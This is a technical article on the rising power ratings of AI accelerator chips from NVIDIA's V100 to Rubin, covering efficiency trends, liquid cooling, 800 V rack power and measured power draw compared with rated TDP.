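# The rising power rating of AI accelerator chips

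## What the rating means, and its rise from 300 to 700 watts (2017 to 2023)

Most of the computing behind artificial intelligence happens on accelerators, chips built to do very large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD sells competing GPUs, while Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium. Makers usually give each chip a power rating in watts, called its thermal design power (TDP). The V100, NVIDIA's leading data-center chip of 2017, has a TDP of 300 W. The H100 of 2022 is rated at 700 W, and by 2025 ratings had reached 1,400 W.

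Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so engineers can use TDP to size fans, pipes and power supplies. Forecasters also multiply it by the number of chips sold to estimate how much electricity AI will need. TDP suits the engineers much better because it is a ceiling, and a chip can spend much of its working life below it.

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the unit sold as one chip, and it may hold several dies along with stacks of memory; the V100's package has one large processor die and four memory stacks. A node is one server, typically with four or eight accelerators plus ordinary processors, memory and network cards. An accelerator's TDP covers the memory in its package but not the rest of the node. Eight H100s have a combined TDP of 5.6 kW, but NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, uses 10 kW, according to the chip analyst Linley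 Gwennap in *It's Getting Hot In Here*.

### A limit that the maker chooses

NVIDIA's *Power Primer*, a guide to measuring the power of graphics hardware, defines TDP as both the most power that a component may draw in a real-world application and the most heat that the cooling system can remove under real-world conditions. In practice, makers treat these as one number. For the V100, NVIDIA (2017) listed 300 W as the TDP in a white paper, and NVIDIA (2019) listed the same 300 W as the maximum power consumption in a datasheet.

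The chip enforces the limit through its clock speed, the number of steps it takes each second. Each step uses energy, so a slower clock means less power. On the A100, which followed the V100, a feature named GPU Boost continually adjusts the clock to get as much performance as NVIDIA's power cap and temperature limits allow. If a heavy job would push the draw past the cap, the chip lowers the clock. Operators can see this happen through a status code, listed in NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, which shows that power-control software is holding the clock below the requested speed. A separate hardware safeguard cuts the clock by half or more if the chip gets too hot.

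A manufacturer can give the same chip different TDPs. NVIDIA sold the V100 die in 300 W and 250 W versions, and Wccftech reported a 150 W version for the largest data centers. Customers can also lower the power limit themselves. For example, NVIDIA suggested that a V100 limited to 50–60% of its TDP could still deliver 75–85% of its maximum performance.

TDP also does not measure average consumption. In the same white paper, NVIDIA acknowledged that many workloads never use the V100's full 300 W, and advised data-center designers to set their limits by the heaviest job they expected. That advice is sensible for protecting a circuit breaker, but an annual electricity bill estimated the same way would be too high.

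### The ratings, chip by chip

NVIDIA and AMD sell accelerators in two physical forms, and comparisons that mix them are misleading. A plug-in card fits into a standard expansion slot (PCIe) in an ordinary server. A server module lies flat on a special board that holds several modules and has more room for a heat sink and heavier power wiring. NVIDIA calls its modules SXM, while AMD uses an industry standard called OAM.

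| Accelerator | Year | Plug-in card | Server module |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 2017 | 250 W | 300 W |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 250 W (40 GB), 300 W (80 GB) | 400 W |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 300–350 W | up to 700 W |
| AMD MI100 | 2020 | 300 W | none |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | none | 500 W, 560 W peak |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | none | 750 W |

Before 2017, power ratings rose slowly. NVIDIA's K40 had a TDP of 235 W, the M40 had 250 W, and the P100, released in 2016, had 300 W. The V100 stayed at 300 W. Gwennap recalled that chip designers had once regarded 300 W as the upper limit for a high-end part.

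The A100 module raised the rating above 300 W. NVIDIA (2021) rated the module at 400 W with either memory size, though Gwennap put the A100's range at 400 to 500 W. NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100 with a preliminary rating of 700 W. It kept that figure in the product's datasheet and added that customers could configure it.

Almost all of the rise is in the modules. From V100 to H100, the module's rating rose by a factor of 2.3, while the card's rose from 250 W to at most 350 W. Comparing a V100 card with an H100 module gives a factor of 2.8, but part of that increase comes from switching from a card to a module.

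AMD's figures have this problem because the company switched from a card to a module between generations. The MI100 was a card with a peak of 300 W. The MI250X, which followed a year later, is a module with two dies in one package, and AMD rates it at 500 W with a peak of 560 W. AMD's datasheet for the series lists those two numbers under "Passive & Liquid" cooling, which suggests that the higher one is for liquid-cooled machines. The MI300X has eight compute dies and a "Maximum TBP" of 750 W. TBP is a rating for board power and not strictly a TDP, though buyers use it in the same way. The MI300X's rating was the highest yet for an OAM module, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD MI300X Guzzles Power, Rated for 750 Watts* pointed out, but still below the 1,000 W that the standard allows.

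### Why the limit rose

The power of a digital chip follows a simple formula:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency + leakage

Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a capacitance, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the supply voltage. Activity is the share of circuits that switch each clock cycle, and frequency is the number of cycles per second. Leakage is current that flows through transistors even when they are off.

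For decades, chip designers could use the relationships in this formula to fit more transistors in the same area without increasing power. Suppose a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size, so that twice as many fit in the same area. Each transistor's capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value. If designers lower the voltage to 0.7 of its old value and raise the frequency by a factor of 1.4, each transistor uses about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4). With twice as many transistors, the power per square millimeter stays about the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974.

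This scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, when the voltage stopped falling at around one volt. A transistor that must switch quickly at a low voltage needs a low threshold for turning on, and leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops. If voltage stays constant while frequency keeps rising, each transistor uses as much power as before, and power per square millimeter doubles with every generation. Even at a constant frequency, it rises by 40%. The V100 ran at a little under one volt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* (2017), so more than 300 amperes flowed into it.

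Newer manufacturing processes reduced power less than their makers advertised. Foundries promised 20–30% less power per transistor with each generation, but Gwennap argued that narrower metal wires have more resistance, which cancels most or all of the gain in a typical processor. Designers who wanted more performance had to use the extra transistors and leave the cooling to their customers. AI chips led the rise in power, but Broadcom's network switch chips also went from 300 W to about 450 W in one generation.

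NVIDIA's own numbers roughly bear Gwennap out for the later step. Dividing the module's rating by the transistor count gives about 14 billionths of a watt per transistor for the V100, 7.4 for the A100 and 8.8 for the H100. The first step was a large saving. In the second, power per transistor went up, with a clock about 1.3 times as fast. Allow for the clock and the newer process saved perhaps a tenth. (This is crude, since the rating also covers memory.)

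NVIDIA couldn't spread the heat over a much bigger die either. The machines that print chips expose at most about 858 mm² at a time, and all three dies already exceed 810 mm². AMD instead put several dies in one package, which spreads the heat out but still raises the power per package.

The last watts below a chip's power limit add little speed, because a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, power grows with the cube of the clock speed, and halving the power reduces the speed by only about a fifth. The products come close to this. NVIDIA claimed that the V100 keeps up to 80% of its performance at half power, and the 350 W card version of the H100 has 76% of the 700 W module's peak 16-bit speed.

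The reason is probably the price of the chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the H100's release price at $34,000. A buyer who gives up a fifth of its performance therefore gives up nearly $7,000 worth of hardware. Saving 350 W around the clock for four years, at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, is worth about $1,000. Savings on cooling and electrical equipment narrow the gap, but it remains wide. The lower limit is better where a site has no spare power and can't get more, because the operator can run more chips on the same supply. NVIDIA advertised up to 40% more computing per rack for V100s in this mode.

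### More watts and more work per watt

Accelerators did not become less efficient as their power ratings rose. This is easy to check by comparing the three NVIDIA modules, because their dies are nearly the same size.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | 815 mm² | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Transistors | 21.1 billion | 54.2 billion | 80 billion |
| Rated power | 300 W | 400 W | 700 W |
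| Rated power per mm² of die | 0.37 W | 0.48 W | 0.86 W |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 312 trillion | about 990 trillion |
| The same, per watt | 0.42 trillion | 0.78 trillion | 1.41 trillion |

The speeds are for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training neural networks. NVIDIA's headline figure for the H100, 1,979 trillion, is twice as high because it includes the gain from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic when enough of a network's values are zero. The V100 lacked this feature, so a fair comparison uses half the headline figure.

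The H100 is about eight times as fast as the V100 and is rated for 2.3 times the power, so it does 3.4 times as much work per watt. Most of that improvement came from design. NVIDIA attributed the H100's speed gain over the A100 to 22% more processing cores, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and twice as much work per core in each clock cycle. The doubling came from new versions of the tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation. NVIDIA also cut the power needed to deliver numbers to these circuits by up to 30%.

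Across a wider set of chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of the best GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years as of October 2024. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview gives the same 40% rate but a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because efficiency growing 40% a year doubles in about two years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years implies growth of only 29% a year.

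By the makers' figures, peak speed per watt rose about 28% a year over the five years from the V100 to the H100, and about 41% a year over the three years from AMD's MI100 to its MI300X. The V100 is a high baseline because it was the first NVIDIA GPU with tensor cores and already included the largest single gain. A rate between 30% and 40% a year seems reasonable. All of these ratios divide a peak speed by a power limit, and a chip that hits the limit slows down and misses the peak, so the ratios are better for comparing chips than for predicting how any one chip will perform.

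### Carrying the heat away

However efficiently a chip computes, its cooling system has to remove all the heat it produces. The H100 gives off 86 W per square centimeter of die, or somewhat less if the memory stacks' share of the power is subtracted. An 18 cm electric stove ring running at 1,800 W gives off about 7 W per square centimeter.

Once the heat is out of the die, air or liquid has to carry it off, and the amount needed follows from another short formula:

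heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Warming one kilogram of air by 1°C takes about 1,005 joules, which is the specific heat of air. If the air passing a 1,400 W chip warms by 15°C, the chip needs 1,400 ÷ (1,005 × 15), or 0.093 kg of air each second, which is about 80 liters. A server with eight of these chips needs more than 600 liters a second, through a box about half a meter wide.

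Water's specific heat is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per °C, and a liter of it weighs some 800 times as much as a liter of air. If the water warms by only 10°C, the same chip needs 0.033 kg of it a second, or two liters a minute, which a thin hose can supply.

The V100 needed about a fifth as much air as a 1,400 W chip, and fans could provide it. Even so, Tom's Hardware reported in 2017 that most of NVIDIA's supercomputing customers were already choosing custom liquid cooling for it. The H100 was a bigger problem for ordinary data centers, starting with their wiring. Gwennap wrote that many of them supplied around 15 kW to each rack, enough for dozens of standard servers but only one DGX H100.

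## Past 1,000 watts per chip, and the move to liquid-cooled racks (2024 to 2026)

NVIDIA announced the B200, its successor to the H100, in 2024 as part of its Blackwell generation. In an ordinary eight-GPU server, the B200 has a TDP of 1,000 W. In the GB200, a board that joins two GPUs to an NVIDIA processor, each GPU can go up to 1,200 W, according to a comparison of NVIDIA systems by Sun. An updated version, the B300, reached 1,400 W in 2025. Rubin, the 2026 generation, probably has a maximum of 2,300 W.

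| Accelerator | Year | Compute dies per package | Rating | Cooling | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200, eight-GPU server | 2024 | 2 | 1,000 W | air or liquid | maker |
| NVIDIA B200 in GB200 | 2024 | 2 | up to 1,200 W | mostly liquid | maker |
| NVIDIA B300, eight-GPU server | 2025 | 2 | 1,100 W | air or liquid | maker |
| NVIDIA B300 in GB300 | 2025 | 2 | up to 1,400 W | mostly liquid | maker |
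| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 1,800 W or 2,300 W | liquid | analysts |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 8 | 1,000 W | air or liquid | maker |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 8 | 1,400 W | mostly liquid | maker |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | several | about 1,700 W | liquid | analysts |

The die counts can be compared only within one company's products, because AMD's compute dies are much smaller than NVIDIA's. AMD's power ratings have otherwise followed a similar path to NVIDIA's. The figure for the MI455X, part of AMD's MI400 series, is a projection from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

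Google and Amazon mostly rent out their accelerators instead of selling them, and they have generally not published power ratings for recent ones. Google has said that a full installation of Ironwood, its 2025 TPU, has 9,216 liquid-cooled chips and draws nearly 10 MW. That is almost 1,100 W per chip, but the total presumably includes other equipment, so the chip's own rating should be lower. Analysts' rough estimates for Amazon's chips are 500 W for Trainium2 and 1,000 W for Trainium3.

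### What NVIDIA has published about Rubin

Rubin's main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says it is in full production. The server maker Supermicro began shipping these racks in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026).

NVIDIA's specification table gives the Rubin GPU's speed and memory but no wattage. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) pointed out that at the Hot Chips conference, the company listed Rubin's headline specifications for an entire 100 MW site. NVIDIA does publish a TDP for the rack, 227 kW with the GPUs at their highest power setting. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* uses the same figure to size the cooling.

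The 2,300 W figure for a single chip comes from outside NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware attributed it to the investment bank KeyBanc, which said that NVIDIA had raised the limit from 1,800 W to stay well ahead of AMD's MI455X. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the same two numbers but described them as two settings of one chip.

The Rubin rack's power rating supports the higher number. In a GB300 rack, 72 GPUs at 1,400 W account for 101 kW of the rack's 135 kW, or 75%. If Rubin GPUs take the same share of their rack's 227 kW, each one gets about 2,350 W. At 1,800 W each, they would leave 97 kW for everything else, nearly three times the amount in a GB300 rack.

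### Why one chip has several ratings

A chip's power limit depends partly on the server around it. The B200 can run at 1,200 W in a GB200 because liquid removes its heat, while an eight-GPU server may have only air cooling. NVIDIA also designed a 700 W version, the B100, to fit into existing H100 servers without changes to their power supplies or cooling. AMD similarly made the MI350X, a 1,000 W version of the MI355X.

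Rubin's two power ratings are software settings. MaxP is the highest, and MaxQ is the one NVIDIA considers best for performance per watt. Chu and colleagues put MaxP at 2,300 W and MaxQ at 1,800 W, and add that customers can choose any limit up to the maximum. Moving 72 GPUs from MaxQ to MaxP adds 36 kW, about 20% of the rack's power, but according to Chu and colleagues, performance rises by much less than 20%. The V100 and H100 also gained little speed as they approached maximum power.

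NVIDIA advises builders to size the wiring and cooling at each rack for MaxP, which is 2,300 W per GPU, since any rack might need that much. It advises them to size the building's water loop for MaxQ, which is 1,800 W per GPU.

### Growth rates, and power per die

The top rating grew by about 21% a year, from 300 W in 2017 to 1,400 W in 2025. Extending the series to Rubin in 2026 raises the rate to about 25% at Rubin's 2,300 W setting but only 22% at its 1,800 W setting, so most of the apparent acceleration depends on the choice of setting. Ratings for GPUs in eight-GPU servers grew more slowly, by about 18% a year from the V100 to the 1,100 W B300.

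The number of compute dies per package also rose over this period, from one large die in the H100 to two in Blackwell and Rubin. NVIDIA's product names have made this hard to follow. In 2025 the company began counting each die as a GPU and named its planned Rubin rack NVL144, but it later went back to counting packages and renamed the rack NVL72.

| | H100 | B200 in GB200 | B300 in GB300 | Rubin at 2,300 W |
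|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rated power per compute die | 700 W | 600 W | 700 W | 1,150 W |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | about 990 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
| The same, per watt | 1.41 trillion | 2.08 trillion | 1.79 trillion | 1.74 trillion |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | none | 10,000 trillion | 15,000 trillion | 35,000 trillion |
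| The same, per watt | none | 8.3 trillion | 10.7 trillion | 15.2 trillion |

Up to the GB300, the whole increase over the H100 came from adding a second die. Rubin is different: its power per die is 1,150 W, or 900 W at the lower setting. (This overstates the change a little, because NVIDIA moved Rubin's input and output circuits to separate small dies, and their power is in the total.)

Chu and colleagues report that Rubin has 60% more transistors than Blackwell and a 25% faster clock. If each transistor used the same energy per switch as before, those two changes would double the power. Rubin's rating is 1.9 times the GB200's, which suggests that the new manufacturing process saved very little power. Gwennap argued roughly the same about earlier generations.

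Rubin's efficiency depends on the precision of the arithmetic. At full power, it does fewer 16-bit operations per watt than the GB200 did two years earlier. Nearly all of the improvement is in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but good enough for a growing share of AI work. NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores only for those formats. For operators who still rely on 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is faster but may not use less electricity per operation.

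### From 40 kW to 227 kW in a rack

An air-cooled rack of four DGX H100 servers holds 32 GPUs and draws about 40 kW, or 10 kW per server. The GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's first mass-market product to fill a whole rack, draws about 120 to 132 kW. Its 72 GPUs account for about 86 kW of that (72 × 1.2 kW), and the rest goes to CPUs, switches, network cards and power conversion. Lenovo rates its version of the GB300 rack at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW.

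Higher chip power accounts for less than half of the increase in rack power from H100 to GB200 racks. The number of GPUs per rack rose by a factor of 2.25, while the power per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, rose from 1.25 kW to about 1.7 kW. From GB200 to Rubin, the number of GPUs per rack stayed at 72, so the whole increase came from more power per GPU.

NVIDIA packed 72 GPUs into one rack so that it could connect them with copper. A large AI model doesn't fit on one GPU, and the GPUs that share it constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link. In an NVL72 rack, about 5,000 copper cables behind the servers connect every GPU to a set of switches, and NVIDIA describes the result as one giant GPU. Electrical signals fade as they travel through copper, and sooner at higher data rates, so at NVLink's speed the cables can be only a meter or two long.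 Optical fiber reaches much further, but it needs extra parts to turn electrical signals into light and back, which cost money and use power. Because the copper cables are so short, the GPUs have to sit close together, which concentrates their heat in one place.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's next gen AI superchips will reportedly consume up to 1,000W* quotes Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, who told investors early in 2024 that a 1,000 W GPU did not need direct liquid cooling. Clarke was right, since manufacturers sell air-cooled servers with eight B200s, but these are tall boxes with room for large heat sinks and fans. A GB300 tray holds four GPUs and two processors, rated at 6.2 kW in total, in a case only 4.4 cm high. One 1,400 W chip needs 80 liters of air a second, and by the same heat formula a 135 kW rack would need about 7,700 liters a second.

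Many data centers weren't ready for racks like this, so NVIDIA offered them a version of the GB200 system that split the 72 GPUs across two racks connected by cables. It offers no such option for Rubin.

With Rubin, chip power alone has become a reason for liquid cooling. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server vendor 2CRSi, lists direct-to-chip liquid cooling as a requirement even for an eight-GPU Rubin server, which uses about 24 kW. Without big heat sinks and fans, these servers are also small enough to stack densely. Supermicro fits nine of them, or 72 GPUs, into one rack, which would draw about 216 kW. That is almost the same density as an NVL72, without a copper network that spans the rack.

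Dell has a liquid-cooled rack for 144 Rubin GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *Dell Unveils Vera Rubin Rack Supporting 144 GPUs*. At 1,800 to 2,300 W each, the GPUs alone could draw 259 to 331 kW. Supermicro's newest cooling system can handle up to 360 kW per rack.

### Cooling with warm liquid

In direct-to-chip cooling, a pump moves liquid through a metal plate pressed against the chip. The liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water loop. Most of these systems still needed some air cooling. Lenovo's GB300 rack sends about 90% of its heat into liquid, and fans remove the rest from drives, network modules and power boards. At 135 kW per rack, the fans remove about 13.5 kW, close to what many data centers supplied to a whole rack when the H100 arrived.

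Rubin's compute trays have no fans. Each circuit board has its own cold plate, and the channels in the GPU's plate are 100 microns apart, compared with 150 in Blackwell's. In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, Parker (2026) called Rubin the world's first AI infrastructure with 100% liquid cooling. That claim is doubtful, since Chu and colleagues point to a fully liquid-cooled system that HPE announced in 2024 and to similar methods in older supercomputers.

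NVIDIA allows the coolant to enter a Rubin rack at up to 45°C. Warm coolant makes it much easier to get rid of heat outdoors, because heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler. When the air outside is at 35°C, a radiator with a fan (a dry cooler) is enough to supply coolant at 45°C. If the coolant had to be at 25°C, the operator would need a chiller, which is a large refrigerator that uses a lot of electricity. Parker cites an industry estimate that each degree of warmer water cuts the energy cost of cooling by about 4%.

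A site's need for other cooling equipment still depends on the weather. According to NVIDIA, a site in Ireland might need it only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need some for much of the year and chillers on the hottest days.

The coolant leaves the rack at about 55°C. Carrying away 227 kW with a 10°C rise takes about 325 liters of water a minute, and slightly more with the antifreeze that NVIDIA specifies. Letting the coolant heat up further would reduce the flow needed, but Chu and colleagues expect a maximum outlet temperature of about 65°C. Raising the inlet temperature leaves the coolant less room to warm before it reaches that limit, so the operator may need bigger pumps.

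Chu and colleagues see 45°C water as one more step in an existing trend. Some Blackwell systems could already take water above 40°C, yet most operators designed for 20 to 30°C. Chu and colleagues also expect many operators to keep their chillers for a while, as a backup and because the same building may house other equipment. NVIDIA's temperature limit lets operators save the energy chillers use, but only if they build their sites for water that warm.

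### Supplying the power at 800 volts

Delivering power to a rack also produces heat. Power is voltage times current, so a rack with a low supply voltage needs a very large current. Conductors lose power as heat, equal to the square of the current times their resistance.

NVIDIA's racks distribute power at about 50 V through a busbar, a vertical copper bar at the back. At 50 V, 227 kW requires 4,540 amperes. Chu and colleagues report that the Rubin rack's busbar is rated for more than 5,000 amperes, up from 2,900 in Blackwell racks, and needs liquid cooling. Inside the trays, NVIDIA has already raised the voltage supplied to each board from 12 V in Blackwell to 50 V in Rubin. A Rubin board with two GPUs and a processor draws about 4,800 W, which is 96 amperes at 50 V. At 12 V it would need 400 amperes, and the loss in the same conductor would be 17 times as high.

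NVIDIA plans to supply later racks with direct current at 800 V. Delivering the 227 kW would then take only 284 amperes. The loss in the same conductor would fall by a factor of 256, though designers would use some of that gain to make the copper thinner.

For now, 800 V power is optional and does not reach the servers. A customer can put the power supplies in a separate rack that sends 800 V to the GPU rack, but Rubin's trays accept only 50 V, so the GPU rack still needs converters and its heavy busbar. Roach (2026), in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, reported a demonstration of 800 V equipment in NVIDIA's laboratory. NVIDIA says the manufacturer Foxconn is building a 40 MW data center in Taiwan for 800 V power.

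### Kyber and the 600 kW rack

800 V is mainly intended for a future rack named Kyber, designed for Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, and originally due in 2027. NVIDIA planned it with 144 packages of four compute dies each, or 576 dies in all. Walton, in *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*, put its power at around 600 kW. At 50 V, the rack would need 12,000 amperes.

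Kyber's schedule is in dispute, and the cause is again the copper. Connecting 144 GPUs would take more than 20,000 cables, so NVIDIA designed a circuit board to replace them, with trays plugging into it from both sides. The board has 78 layers and is very hard to make. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis said that these problems had delayed Kyber to 2028 and that NVIDIA had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). NVIDIA denied the delay and said that its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Days later it repeated that its roadmap was intact, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the reported Kyber delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

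According to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese account of SemiAnalysis's posts, the firm also said that NVIDIA had canceled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept only a two-die version with about half the performance. If that is right, the 600 kW estimate describes a rack that NVIDIA no longer plans to build. A Kyber rack with 144 two-die packages would draw about 450 kW if each package and its share of the rack used as much power as a Rubin GPU and its share do now.

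## How much of the rated power is used: measurements from 2024 to 2026

For years, researchers estimated the electricity used to train an AI model by multiplying the TDP of its chips by the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). They used this method because power readings are rarely available months after a training run, and companies have become more secretive about them. TDPs are public, and developers often publish GPU-hours, the unit in which cloud companies bill for training. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* that Meta estimated the carbon footprint of its Llama models this way.

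Mytton writes in *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* that treating TDP as the actual power draw is a common error. NVIDIA now describes TDP as "not a prediction of observed workload power".

### Whole H100 nodes in training

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power use of a complete eight-GPU H100 node at Brookhaven National Laboratory, including its processors, memory and fans. The manufacturer rates the node at 10.2 kW. The researchers trained an image classifier twice, once with small batches and once with large ones (a batch is the set of images processed at each step), and then a language model with 13 billion parameters. They also ran programs designed to load the hardware as heavily as possible.

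| Job | Median node power | Share of rating | Average GPU load | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% | none | not applicable |
| Image classifier, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 46% | 36% | 123 kWh |
| Image classifier, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 61% | 77% | 30 kWh |
| Language model | 7.92 kW | 78% | 93% | 62 kWh |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | 78% | 100% | 8 kWh |
| GPU and CPU stress test | 8.43 kW | 83% | 100% | 10.5 kWh |

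Power draw peaked at 8.42 kW with the language model, about 18% below the rating. The highest peak in any test was 8.48 kW, during the combined stress test, which was still about 1.7 kW below the rating.

With small batches, the image classifier drew about 1.6 kW less power but used four times as much electricity, because it took 27 hours instead of five.

Because one node in one laboratory is limited evidence, Newkirk and colleagues added readings from Sustainable Metal Cloud, which had trained models on up to 64 H100 nodes for a public benchmark. The Brookhaven language model had the highest average of any run, at 7.79 kW per node, or 76% of the rating. A much larger model, with 175 billion parameters and trained on 64 nodes, averaged almost the same, at 7.67 kW per node. Single nodes briefly reached 8.76 kW.

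From these runs, Newkirk and colleagues fitted a formula for a node's average power:

node power = 1.86 kW + A × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

Here x is the number of arithmetic operations each node performs per training step, and 1.86 kW is the idle power. A is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for convolutional networks, an older image-processing design that slides small filters across a picture. Power rises with x but levels off. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 7.3 kW for the Brookhaven language model, which needed about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per step.

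The formula's energy estimates were off by about 11% on average for the runs used to fit it, and by 5% for four other runs. Multiplying the hours by the chips' TDP gave an average error of 27%, and multiplying them by the node's rating gave 37%. The TDP method usually gives an estimate that is too low, because the chips' combined 5.6 kW leaves out the rest of the node, while the node's rating usually gives one that is too high, because it assumes that every part is at its maximum.

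Newkirk and colleagues considered a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s that trains a model for 90 days. Their formula gives an energy use of about 49 GWh, including cooling and losses, while the node rating gives 68 GWh.

### Chips measured ten times a second

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of four-GPU H100 nodes at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. They read the power counters built into the GPUs and CPUs every 0.1 seconds. These counters don't cover the fans, network cards and other parts, so the readings should be compared with the combined TDP of the node's four GPUs and two CPUs, which is 3.52 kW.

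The measurements of inference (running a finished model to answer requests) used a 70-billion-parameter language model. Power rose with the number of requests and then leveled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kW, about 80% of the rating. Power was far less steady when training an image generator on 16 nodes, where the total swung between about 12 and 48 kW, against a combined rating of 56 kW.

Power draw also fluctuated during fine-tuning, in which a finished model gets further training on new data, as the GPUs repeatedly paused to exchange results and move data to and from the CPUs' memory. Vercellino and colleagues used the fine-tuning and image-training measurements to simulate a 10 MW data center. In the busiest version, where nearly all nodes were occupied more than half the time, median power was 7.0 MW. That is about 2.5 kW per node, or 70% of the rating.

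An H100 can nevertheless run close to its 700 W limit. A benchmark that solves large systems of equations held each GPU at about 695 W, and average power under a stress program called gpu-burn was 668 W.

### When the chip waits

*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured the newer B200 and B300, which have TDPs of 1,000 W and 1,100 W, in eight-GPU servers. Its figures are for a single chip.

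| Job | B200, share of TDP | B300, share of TDP | B300 speed relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer, inference | 97% | 95% | 1.21 |
| Large vision transformer, training | 93% | 92% | 1.16 |
| EfficientNet-B4, inference | 65% | 57% | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, inference | 80% | 53% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50, training | 58% | 46% | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, inference | 76% | 36% | 0.18 |

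A vision transformer processes images with the same kind of network that language models use. The other three models are convolutional networks. On one of them, ConvNeXt-Base, the B300 drew only about 400 W and was less than a fifth as fast as the B200.

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which the CPU launches one after another. The vision transformer consists mostly of a few matrix multiplications, each large enough to occupy the whole chip. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base need many small kernels, and the chip sits idle between them. On average, fewer of its circuits switch in each clock cycle, so it draws less power.

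The researchers had placed the images in the GPU's own memory beforehand, which rules out a slow supply of data. The CPU may instead take too long to launch each kernel, or NVIDIA's software library may not yet choose good convolution kernels for the B300. Zand and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct, but the library seems the more likely cause. The B200 was much faster with the same library version, and two B300 servers with different CPU resources matched to within 0.13% on these networks. If the library is the cause, a software update could raise both the B300's speed and its power.

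GPUs also wait while AI agents use tools. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a whole server with two 600 W GPUs while an agent worked on software-engineering tasks. The two GPUs together drew about 800 W while the model generated text. Their combined draw fell to about 150 W when the agent ran a tool, such as a shell command or a set of tests, while the CPUs kept working.

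These drops were deep but must have taken up little of the time, because the GPUs still averaged 785 W. An agent that spends longer on its tools would lower the average further. The whole server averaged 1,406 W, of which the GPUs used 56%. Across all the jobs that Luo and colleagues tested, the GPUs' share stayed between 55% and 59%.

### Why a node stays below its rating

A chip can run close to its power limit while its node draws much less than the combined maximum of its parts. Latif et al. and Vercellino et al. both ran gpu-burn on H100s, so their results can be combined. If the eight GPUs at Brookhaven also drew 668 W each, or 95% of their limit, they accounted for 5.3 kW of the node's 7.97 kW. The other parts would then have drawn about 2.6 kW, or 57% of the 4.6 kW that the node's rating allows for them.

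Stressing the CPUs as well raised the power draw of the other parts to about 3.1 kW. The network cards, drives and fans probably account for the remaining gap, since the stress test made little use of the network and the room was at a cool 24°C. A manufacturer has to allow for a customer who pushes any of these parts to its maximum, though few jobs push all of them at once.

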